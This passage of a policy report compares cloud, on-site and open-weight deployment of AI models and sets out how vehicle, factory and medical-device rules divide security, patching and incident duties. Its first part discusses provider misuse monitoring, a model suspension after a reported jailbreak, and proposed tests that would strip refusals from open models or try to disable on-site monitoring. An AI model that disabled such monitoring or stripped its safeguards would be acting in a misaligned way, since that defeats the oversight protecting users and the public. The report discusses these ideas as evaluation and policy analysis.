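The two designs differ in who learns about a problem. Anthropic sends alerts to the customer, whose staff handle them. This works well when a thief has stolen an employee's login, because the customer wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does, but it works badly if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI receives a limited signal that lets it act against such a customer, though it has to judge the case without seeing what the customer wrote. Anthropic's approach also requires the customer to have staff to review the alerts, which is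 easier for a large bank than for a clinic.

Neither company has promised never to access customers' content, so these terms also lack the irrevocable promise the utility wanted. OpenAI may, with written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer. In some cases of severe risk, its employees may then read content that the classifiers flag.

Both designs let a provider run detection software on data it does not hold. The AWS arrangement does the same inside the customer's building, where it works only if the customer cannot change the monitoring software.

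### Nineteen days without two models

On 12 June 2026, customers saw how quickly a provider can withdraw a model. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

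The order gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, and said the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, already known software flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that in late June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, about 19 days after the order.

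The episode supports both sides. The cloud made it possible to stop everyone at once, which would have been important if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the government apparently feared, and which nobody could have done with copies on thousands of customers' machines. But customers that had done nothing wrong lost a tool they were paying for, without warning. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

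A customer-run copy would have kept working through the outage if its lease was long enough. With a 30-day lease renewed every hour, a hospital could have used the model for the whole 19 days, while a 24-hour lease would have stopped it by the next evening. Continued use may not have been lawful, however. The hospital could have checked its users' nationality more easily than Anthropic could, though few hospitals would want to divide their staff that way.

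An AI Factory might not have helped. AWS named three organisations as interested in running Claude on site: the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal software firm Forlex and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras. Most of their employees are presumably foreign nationals under US law. Processing data locally helps Akbank comply with Turkish rules and helps Forlex's clients keep legal information confidential. But it does not protect either company from a new US order, because an American company still operates the equipment. Petrobras lists digital sovereignty among its requirements and has said only that it is exploring the service.

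Customers also have reasons to want independence when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. A classifier may block questions from a hospital laboratory that studies dangerous bacteria, and the laboratory cannot adjust it if somebody else runs it. The June retention change also affected customers that had already built products and contracts around zero retention. Infobae, citing TechCrunch, reports that more companies are adopting open models they can run without depending on one AI laboratory.

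### Where the strongest models should run

Keeping the strongest models in provider-run clouds preserves every safeguard in the first table and gives customers no copy to attack. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research organisation RAND, supports this as a protection against theft. Its controls for deployed models include "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices", along with hardware-backed encryption and role-based access. That advice clearly counts against putting valuable weights in phones and cars. It is harder to apply to a locked server room in a hospital, because the hospital would consider the room secure while the provider would still consider it local. In its list, RAND addresses theft and tampering without weighing them against a customer's need for continuity.

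Placing models on customers' sites under hardware controls keeps the data local and most of the safeguards running. The customer must accept an outside operator, and the provider must accept that someone with physical access may defeat the hardware controls. This seems a reasonable trade-off for a bank or hospital with a guarded room, but most small devices lack the necessary hardware.

Publishing the weights gives the customer full control and makes the customer responsible for safeguards. ComplexDiscovery reports on a July 2026 industry letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter soon had 77 signatories, including AMD, Cisco and, after a short delay, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic and Amazon did not sign. Supporters also say that open models let independent researchers study AI directly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* accepts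 this benefit but cautions that the dangers may become clear only after a major incident.

Microsoft and NVIDIA say the customer should then filter inputs, check outputs, limit access and request rates, and keep people in charge of important decisions. The customer should also watch for new ways of misusing the model, because retraining may come too late. A large company can do this, but a clinic would need an integrator to do most of it. Government review may not fill the gap. MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US government's voluntary safety review should cover open models. It apparently leaves them out, although nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

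OpenAI has taken all three positions for different models. It limited its defence agreement to the cloud, allowed AWS to place models on customers' sites, and published the weights of gpt-oss after judging that they added little danger to what was already available. Transformer objects that OpenAI made this judgement by its own rules, without outside oversight. Still, deciding where each model should run is probably more useful than choosing one policy for all of them.

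### Evidence that would help decide

The case for the cloud would be stronger if providers published how many serious attacks they had found in their logs that checks on single exchanges had missed. Anthropic describes "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, but its announcement gives no figures. Keeping customers' records for 30 days is hard to justify if the number is small, while a large number would mean that an isolated copy of a model is more dangerous than it looks.

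The most useful evidence about the security of models on customers' sites would be a published attack test by independent researchers who could open the racks and use the customer's credentials. The test should also include attempts to disable the on-site monitoring, since a customer might find that easier than copying the weights. AWS says its AI Factories meet Anthropic's security requirements, but customers and the public cannot judge that without seeing the requirements and the results.

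The argument over published weights depends on how much they add to an attacker's abilities. Testers could remove the refusals from the best open model and see whether it helps with a cyberattack more than the strongest closed model does with its safeguards on. If the two help about equally, keeping the closed model in the cloud prevents little harm. Anthropic used similar reasoning in June, when it said that other public models could already do what the jailbreak demonstration showed. The result could change with each new model, so testers would have to repeat the comparison.

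A provider may withdraw a model for 19 days, but a badly maintained local server may fail for longer or let an intruder in. A hospital could compare the hours it lost to cloud outages and policy changes with the hours it lost to failures in systems its own staff maintain. If its own systems are less reliable, running the model locally would make the hospital less dependent on the provider but increase its downtime.

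## How the rules for vehicles, factories and hospitals divide responsibility

A carmaker has to look after the security of its cars until the last one is off the road. In a factory, the equipment makers, the installer and the plant operator each have their own security duties. An American hospital relies on a device's maker to write security patches, but usually has to get them installed itself. In all three settings, the law sometimes gives a duty to a party that lacks the data, keys or documents to carry it out.

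The main rules also come from different sources: UN regulations for vehicles, EU law for factories and US law for hospitals. So some of the differences between the settings are differences between legal systems.

### The carmaker's duties after the sale

Two regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) cover vehicles. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) deals with cybersecurity, and Regulation No. 156 deals with software updates. Countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules, but the United States does not. According to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the EU has required cybersecurity approval for new types of car since July 2022 and for existing types since July 2024.

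Approval has two parts. An authority first audits how the maker manages security, and it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The authority then examines each type of vehicle, checks the maker's risk assessment and tests a sample of the protections on a real vehicle.

In the assessment, the maker must consider a long list of threats, including theft of proprietary software and keys from the car, a stolen update key, blocked updates, and cryptography that will soon be obsolete. The list doesn't include a printed sign that misleads a camera model, but the maker must also consider any other relevant risk.

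Only vehicle makers can obtain this approval. A company that supplies a driving model therefore has no direct duty under Regulation 155, and the carmaker has to impose security requirements on that supplier by contract.

The duties continue after production ends, for as long as any vehicle of that type is in use. The maker must keep watching for attacks and deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, it must report what it has found and confirm that its protections still work. If the authority is not satisfied, it can demand a remedy or withdraw the maker's certificate, but withdrawal is a strong threat only to a company that still wants to sell cars.

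The maker may lack the data it needs for this monitoring. UNECE requires the maker to be able to detect attacks from the data and logs of cars on the road, but also to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly their consent. If an owner refuses to share data, the maker may be unable to detect an attack on that car. It can still detect an attack on the whole fleet through its own servers and the cars of owners who agreed, so the missing data matters most for attacks on one person.

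If the maker goes out of business, owners can't take over the updates because they don't have the signing keys. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Germany asked the UN working group on automated vehicles in May 2026 what legal basis supports duties that extend past the end of production, and what happens when a manufacturer ceases operations and can't fulfil them. The question is practical, since the electric carmaker Fisker went bankrupt in 2024.

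The UK has raised another gap concerning companies that run fleets of self-driving vehicles. Regulation 155 requires makers to manage risks from their suppliers, but fleet operators are customers, so this requirement does not cover them. The planned UN rules on automated driving allow remote termination of the driving system, so an attacker who broke into an operator's computers might be able to send commands to its vehicles. The UK wants makers to identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need.

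### Approving a new driving model

Suppose a carmaker wants to send a retrained camera model to cars that are already on the road. The secure delivery of the file is only part of the job. Under Regulation 156, the maker also has to find out whether the car will still match the vehicle that the authority approved:

1. The maker identifies which approved systems the new model affects, such as emergency braking.
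2. It assesses whether the model adds or changes any functions, and whether the old test results still cover the car.
3. If the change affects the approval, the maker goes back to the authority, which can accept the change or require more tests.
4. The maker records the purpose of the update, the target cars, their compatibility and the result of its own tests.
5. It tells the vehicle's user what the update is for, what it changes, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable meanwhile. Afterwards, the user must be able to learn whether it succeeded.

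The maker makes the first judgement itself, which is harder for a neural network than for ordinary software. An engineer who changes ten lines of braking code can trace what depends on them, but retraining may change millions of weights, and the effects can appear in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. A cautious maker would probably repeat all the approval tests that involve the camera, even if it expected the new model to improve the result of only one.

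The last step requires the carmaker to inform the "vehicle user", but not to ask the owner's permission. UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), the official Spanish text, defines the term to include the driver, the owner, an authorised technician and an employee of the manufacturer. Read literally, this definition could let a carmaker meet the duty by informing the mechanic at a dealership.

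GlobalAutoRegs reports that countries have adopted a revised version of Regulation 156, with 42 of the 43 parties present voting in favour. The steps above follow the original version. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations Nos. 13, 13-H, 79, 89, 130* (2026) describes a further plan to let makers seek separate approvals for software on cars already registered and on new ones. This would help when new cars get a better camera, because the maker could keep improving the old model without treating both versions as the same product.

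### An owner who wants to modify the car

The UN regulations put duties on makers and authorities and do not directly forbid owners from changing anything. But UNECE requires the maker to protect the record of the car's software versions against unauthorised changes, and Regulation 155 lists devices plugged into the diagnostic port among the possible routes of attack. Makers can comply most simply by locking the car's computers, which also keeps out the owner and the garage they choose.

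The EU's Court of Justice ruled in October 2023 that a manufacturer may not restrict independent repairers' access to a vehicle with conditions that the EU's vehicle approval law does not contain. Fiat Chrysler's Italian company had required these repairers to register, pay and connect their tools to its servers before they could do certain work through the diagnostic port, and it defended this partly on cybersecurity grounds. The ruling does not entitle an owner to install a different driving model.

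Owners have good reasons to want more control. The car is their property, they may want to fix a fault the maker ignores, and some will still be driving it after support ends. The argument against giving them more control is that a badly modified driving model endangers other people on the road, who have no say in the change and cannot tell that the car has been modified. That argument is convincing for steering and braking but weak for a cabin assistant that is properly separated from the controls.

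Regulation 155 lets a vehicle maker provide a separate environment for aftermarket software but doesn't require it to. A maker that provides one must secure it. Only vehicle makers can apply for cybersecurity approval, so a company that sells an add-on driving device can't apply for its own. In April 2026 the UK presented a concept for approving such devices separately and then approving their installation.

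According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance would require a new approval when a business converts a vehicle, for example into an ambulance or motorhome, unless there is clear evidence that the original approval remains valid. Adding electronic systems, connecting to an unsuitable interface or altering the protection of the wiring could count as relevant to cybersecurity. A related proposal would exempt standard household equipment that takes only power from the vehicle, such as an ordinary fridge in a motorhome, from cyber assessment.

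Whether a private owner may still drive a modified car usually depends on national road law. In Germany, for example, a car loses its operating permit if a change is likely to endanger other road users. Regulation 155 doesn't specify how the maker's yearly report should treat a car whose owner has replaced the software. The maker could reasonably refuse to vouch for the altered part, but it should probably keep supplying patches for the rest.

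### Supplier, integrator and plant operator

The main security standards for factories are the IEC 62443 series. They are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding, and they assign work by role. For the mixing tank described earlier, the division would be roughly as follows:

- The product supplier makes the valve controller. It should develop the controller securely, publish its known weaknesses and supply patches.
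- The integrator connects the controller, the sensors, the AI model and the mediator. It should set up accounts and network barriers, remove default passwords and hand over documentation of what it built.
- The asset owner, which is the plant, decides how much protection each part of the network needs. It controls access, keeps backups and chooses when to install patches.

A separate maintenance contractor may share the integrator's duties, and one company can hold several roles. If a plant's own engineers connect a model to the tank, the plant is its own integrator and should do that work to the same standard as an outside integrator would.

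The plant decides when to patch because patching may require it to stop production and a faulty patch can do as much damage as an attacker. The supplier should tell customers about the patch and test it with its own product. Only the integrator or the plant can test it with everything else on the line.

This scheme has no separate role for the model provider. If the provider sells the model to the plant, the plant can treat it as a product supplier and ask for the same things. If the plant downloads published weights, usually no contract obliges anyone to supply patches, so whoever chose the model should take over the supplier's job of tracking the model's known weaknesses.

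### The EU laws and their dates

Several EU laws make parts of this division legal duties, but many of those duties did not yet apply in December 2026. In July, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus.

| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Directive | Safety of new machines | Applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it |
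| Machinery Regulation | Safety of new machines, including their software | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | AI that performs a safety function in a machine | The Commission must write them, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Security of most connected hardware and software | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 |
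| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | For example, safety components in the water supply | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | For example, many AI medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus made the Machinery Regulation (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) the main law for AI in machines, so that a manufacturer does not need separate assessments for the AI and the machine. Machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to get this treatment, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the law aims to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, and that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

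Under the Omnibus, an AI system used only for quality control is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In a factory, the high-risk rules would therefore not normally cover a model that rejects badly soldered circuit boards, but they would cover one that stops a robot when someone walks too close.

The Cyber Resilience Act puts most of its duties on manufacturers. Once it fully applies, they must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must already warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a weakness in their product. Many larger plants must separately report serious incidents under the EU's NIS2 directive, also starting with a 24-hour warning. One attack on a valve controller could therefore produce two reports, one from the manufacturer and one from the plant, each with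 only part of the information.

Five years of support is short for a factory, where machines often run for twenty. When support ends, the operator still has to protect its workers but can no longer get patches, so it may have to isolate the machine or replace the controller.

The Omnibus may also discourage makers from improving older products. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design, in which case all the requirements apply. A maker with an adequate vision model might therefore put off retraining it. A small security patch should not count as a significant change, but the European Union gives no example that settles whether new weights would.

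### When a plant takes on a manufacturer's duties

A plant that changes a machine can legally become its manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, this happens when it makes a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. Three conditions must all be met:

1. The original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
2. The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
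3. The machine then needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

Two invented examples show how changes to a robot cell affect who is responsible. If the plant retrains the camera model that looks for scratches on finished parts, the change puts no one at risk, so the plant does not become a manufacturer. If the robot's maker supplies and approves a new version of the person-detection model and the plant loads it, responsibility stays with the maker because the maker planned that change.

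In the third case, the plant replaces the person-detection model with its own so that the robot can work faster near people. A risk assessment shows that the cell now needs a light curtain wired into the safety controls. The plant becomes the manufacturer of the modified cell and must assess the risks, prepare the technical file, carry out the required conformity assessment and declare that the cell complies. If the change affects only one machine in a larger line, these duties can be limited to that machine.

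Under the third condition, a plant does not become a manufacturer if a new model makes the robot slightly more dangerous but no new guard is necessary. The plant still has an employer's ordinary duty to provide safe equipment, but the change may get no outside review. The plant should record why it decided that no guard was needed, since an inspector will probably ask for its reasons after an accident.

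Under the Cyber Resilience Act, someone outside the supply chain who substantially modifies a product counts as a manufacturer only if they also make it available on the market. A plant that changes a controller for its own use therefore does not normally take on a manufacturer's duties, but an integrator takes them on if it sells the changed controller to other plants.

Under the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk, also becomes its legal provider. A water company could do this by giving a general language model a safety role in its pumping station. The original provider must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give "targeted technical access" for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one,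 and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The water company would then have all of a provider's duties without any right to the information it needs.

A plant that modifies a machine may be worse off. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary with the text of the changes, lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The listed provisions cover risk management, record-keeping, cybersecurity and incident reporting, but they do not include the article that gives a new provider technical access. Unless the Commission adds something similar, a plant that becomes the manufacturer of a robot cell will have to obtain this access by contract. Authorities may also ask a manufacturer for the source code or programming logic of its safety software, which a plant with a sealed proprietary model could not hand over.

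### The maker of a medical device

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets security duties for medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. It covers applications submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 29 March 2023. The maker must give the FDA a software bill of materials and a plan for finding and handling weaknesses after the sale. The maker must also design the device to be secure and make patches available. Patches for known unacceptable weaknesses must come on a regular cycle, and patches for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks must come as soon as possible.

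In its cybersecurity guidance, revised in June 2025, the FDA asks device makers to describe the threats to a device and the hospital systems around it, show the device's security design, and report tests that include attempts to break in. The guidance is not binding, but a maker that ignores it will probably have to answer the same questions during review.

Section 524B does not require hospitals to install the patches. It also does not apply to devices the FDA authorised before the section took effect, unless the maker changes one in a way that needs a new application. A scanner approved in 2015 may therefore have no patch plan under section 524B, although its maker still has general duties to correct dangerous faults.

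A device maker usually does not need the FDA's permission to release a patch that only improves security. Some hospitals and suppliers have believed otherwise, causing avoidable delays. The maker must still check that the device works properly with the patch. If a hospital installs a general Windows update on a scanner before the maker has checked it, the update may disable the scanner.

Hospitals and device makers must both report incidents. When a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the maker within 10 working days. It reports serious injuries to the maker, or to the FDA if it does not know who the maker is. The maker generally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, and five working days in some urgent cases. If an attacker steals patient data without injuring anyone, the hospital usually has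 to report the breach under US health privacy law instead.

These reports can be hard to write for an AI device. A radiologist may notice a missed tumour months later, and the hospital then needs to know which model version read the scan and what its output was. If those records are in a program that only the maker can open, the hospital has to report an event it can't examine. If the device has no outside connection, the maker has to investigate a fault in a machine it can't reach remotely. A purchase contract should therefore require logs that the hospital can read and export.

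### Approving model changes in advance

A device maker normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can easily be such a change. A predetermined change control plan avoids repeated reviews by letting the FDA approve specified future changes together with the device. Congress gave the FDA this power in December 2022, and the FDA published its final guidance for AI devices two years later.

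The plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, the second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and the third assesses the benefits and risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

Suppose the plan for a scan reader lets the maker retrain it for new brands of scanner, provided it still finds at least 90% of tumours in a test set that nobody used for training. (The figures are invented.) The new model finds 276 of 300 tumours, or 92%. With p as the measured share and n as the number of tumours, the usual approximate 95% range is:

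p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

This gives 92% plus or minus about 3 points, so the true figure could be 89%. With 1,200 tumours and the same 92% result, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points and the low end of the range is above 90%. A good plan should therefore specify the size of the test set and whether the average or the low end has to pass. Otherwise a maker could retrain several times and release whichever version scored highest by chance in a small test.

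If the new model fails, the maker may not release it under the plan. However well the model performs, the maker needs a new review if it wants the model to detect a different disease or if it departs from the approved testing method.

A plan can also let the maker, but not the hospital, create different versions for different hospitals, for example to suit local equipment. The hospital may usually adjust settings that the instructions allow, but if it fine-tunes the model itself and significantly changes the device's performance, the FDA could treat it as a remanufacturer, with many of a manufacturer's duties. The plan does not give the hospital a veto over new versions, so a hospital that wants to first test each update on its own old scans has to negotiate that right.

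An AI medical device sold in Europe that needs an outside assessment will generally also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028. The European Commission has until August 2027 to specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, so that some overlapping duties can be limited.

### A general model the hospital installs itself

A hospital that downloads a language model and runs it on its own server has none of this structure. Nobody has filed a patch plan or a change control plan with the FDA, and there may be no bill of materials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that edge AI puts more responsibility on the organisation that deploys it, and here the hospital bears nearly all of that responsibility. The hospital decides who may change the model, follows the security news for every component, installs the fixes and investigates mistakes,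 and it must also comply fully with health privacy law.

| Question | Regulated scan reader | General model installed by the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Has a regulator reviewed its medical use? | Usually | No |
| Who tests a new version? | The maker, by an approved or reviewed method | The hospital |
| Who provides patches? | The maker | Whoever maintains each component, if anyone does |
| May the hospital fine-tune it? | Generally not without taking on new duties | Yes, if the licence allows it |
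| Whom does the hospital call when it fails? | The maker | Its own staff or a contractor |

The freedom in the right-hand column is useful for drafting letters or arranging appointments. US law excludes purely administrative software from the definition of a medical device, so these uses do not need FDA approval. Software that analyses medical images for diagnosis is normally a medical device.

Problems arise when staff use a model meant for one purpose for the other. A doctor might paste an X-ray into the letter-writing model and ask what it shows. The provider never offered the model for that purpose, and the hospital may not know about it. The rules for commercial makers are more settled than the question of how far the FDA would treat a hospital as a manufacturer of software it adapts and uses only internally. A hospital should not rely on that uncertainty. It can block image uploads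 to the general model and buy a regulated product for reading scans.

### Patches that get stuck between organisations

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is the clearest public evidence that divided responsibility delays patches. It used a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had fixed for supported versions about two months earlier, and it disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts. The UK's National Audit Office found that scanners and similar equipment often contained old software that the vendors managed and the trusts could not update themselves. The vendors' support was often poor. However, most of the infected machines were ordinary computers that the trusts could have patched.

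The FBI warned in September 2022 that 53% of medical and other internet-connected devices in hospitals had known critical weaknesses. The figure came from a company that sells security for such devices, and attackers can't always reach a known weakness. The figure also doesn't separate devices with an available patch that hadn't been installed from devices with no patch, so it can't be used to decide whether the hospital or the maker was to blame.

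Factories had a similar problem in August 2018, when a variant of WannaCry spread through the chipmaker TSMC's plants after a mistake while installing software on a new tool. TSMC first estimated the cost at about 3% of that quarter's revenue. The virus was more than a year old, so either the supplier or the plant could probably have stopped it by checking the tool before it joined the network.

AI servers lengthen the chain, because a processor fix may go from the chip maker to the server maker, then to the medical device maker, and then to the hospital. In the Mior case described earlier, even the server makers had to wait for part of AMD's fix. None of these cases shows how much of the delay came from dividing responsibility, and slow patching is also common within single organisations. Still, each handover adds another party that has to test the patch while the next one waits.

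Buyers can use the contract to shorten the wait for patch approval. A hospital or plant can require the supplier to approve or reject each operating-system patch within a fixed number of days, and to propose a temporary protection if it rejects one. The buyer can also ask for the right to disconnect the machine without breaching the warranty. Small buyers have less bargaining power, so they would benefit if a hospital group or trade association negotiated standard terms.

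### The three settings compared

The table gives the usual position in December 2026, under UN rules for vehicles, EU law for factories and US law for hospitals.

| Question | Vehicles | Factories | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must secure the product? | The vehicle maker, including parts from its suppliers | Supplier, integrator and plant, each for its own part | The device maker; the hospital for its network and any general model it installs |
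| Who may approve a changed model? | The maker, plus the authority if the change affects the approval | The machine's maker; the plant for its own changes, sometimes with a manufacturer's duties | The maker within a plan the FDA has approved; otherwise significant changes need FDA review |
| Who must patch? | The maker supplies the update and normally delivers it | The supplier provides it; the plant decides when to install it | The maker provides it; the hospital arranges installation |
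| Who reports an incident? | The maker, at least yearly and sooner if relevant | The manufacturer for exploited weaknesses; many larger plants for serious incidents | The hospital and the maker, for deaths and serious injuries |
| What may the customer alter? | Little in the driving system; other changes depend on the maker and national road law | Much, but a change that requires new safeguards can make the plant a manufacturer | Permitted settings on a regulated device; almost anything on a general model, subject to its licence |
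| Who may have a duty without the access to meet it? | A maker whose owners refuse to share data | A plant that modifies a sealed model | A hospital that must report a failure it can't examine |
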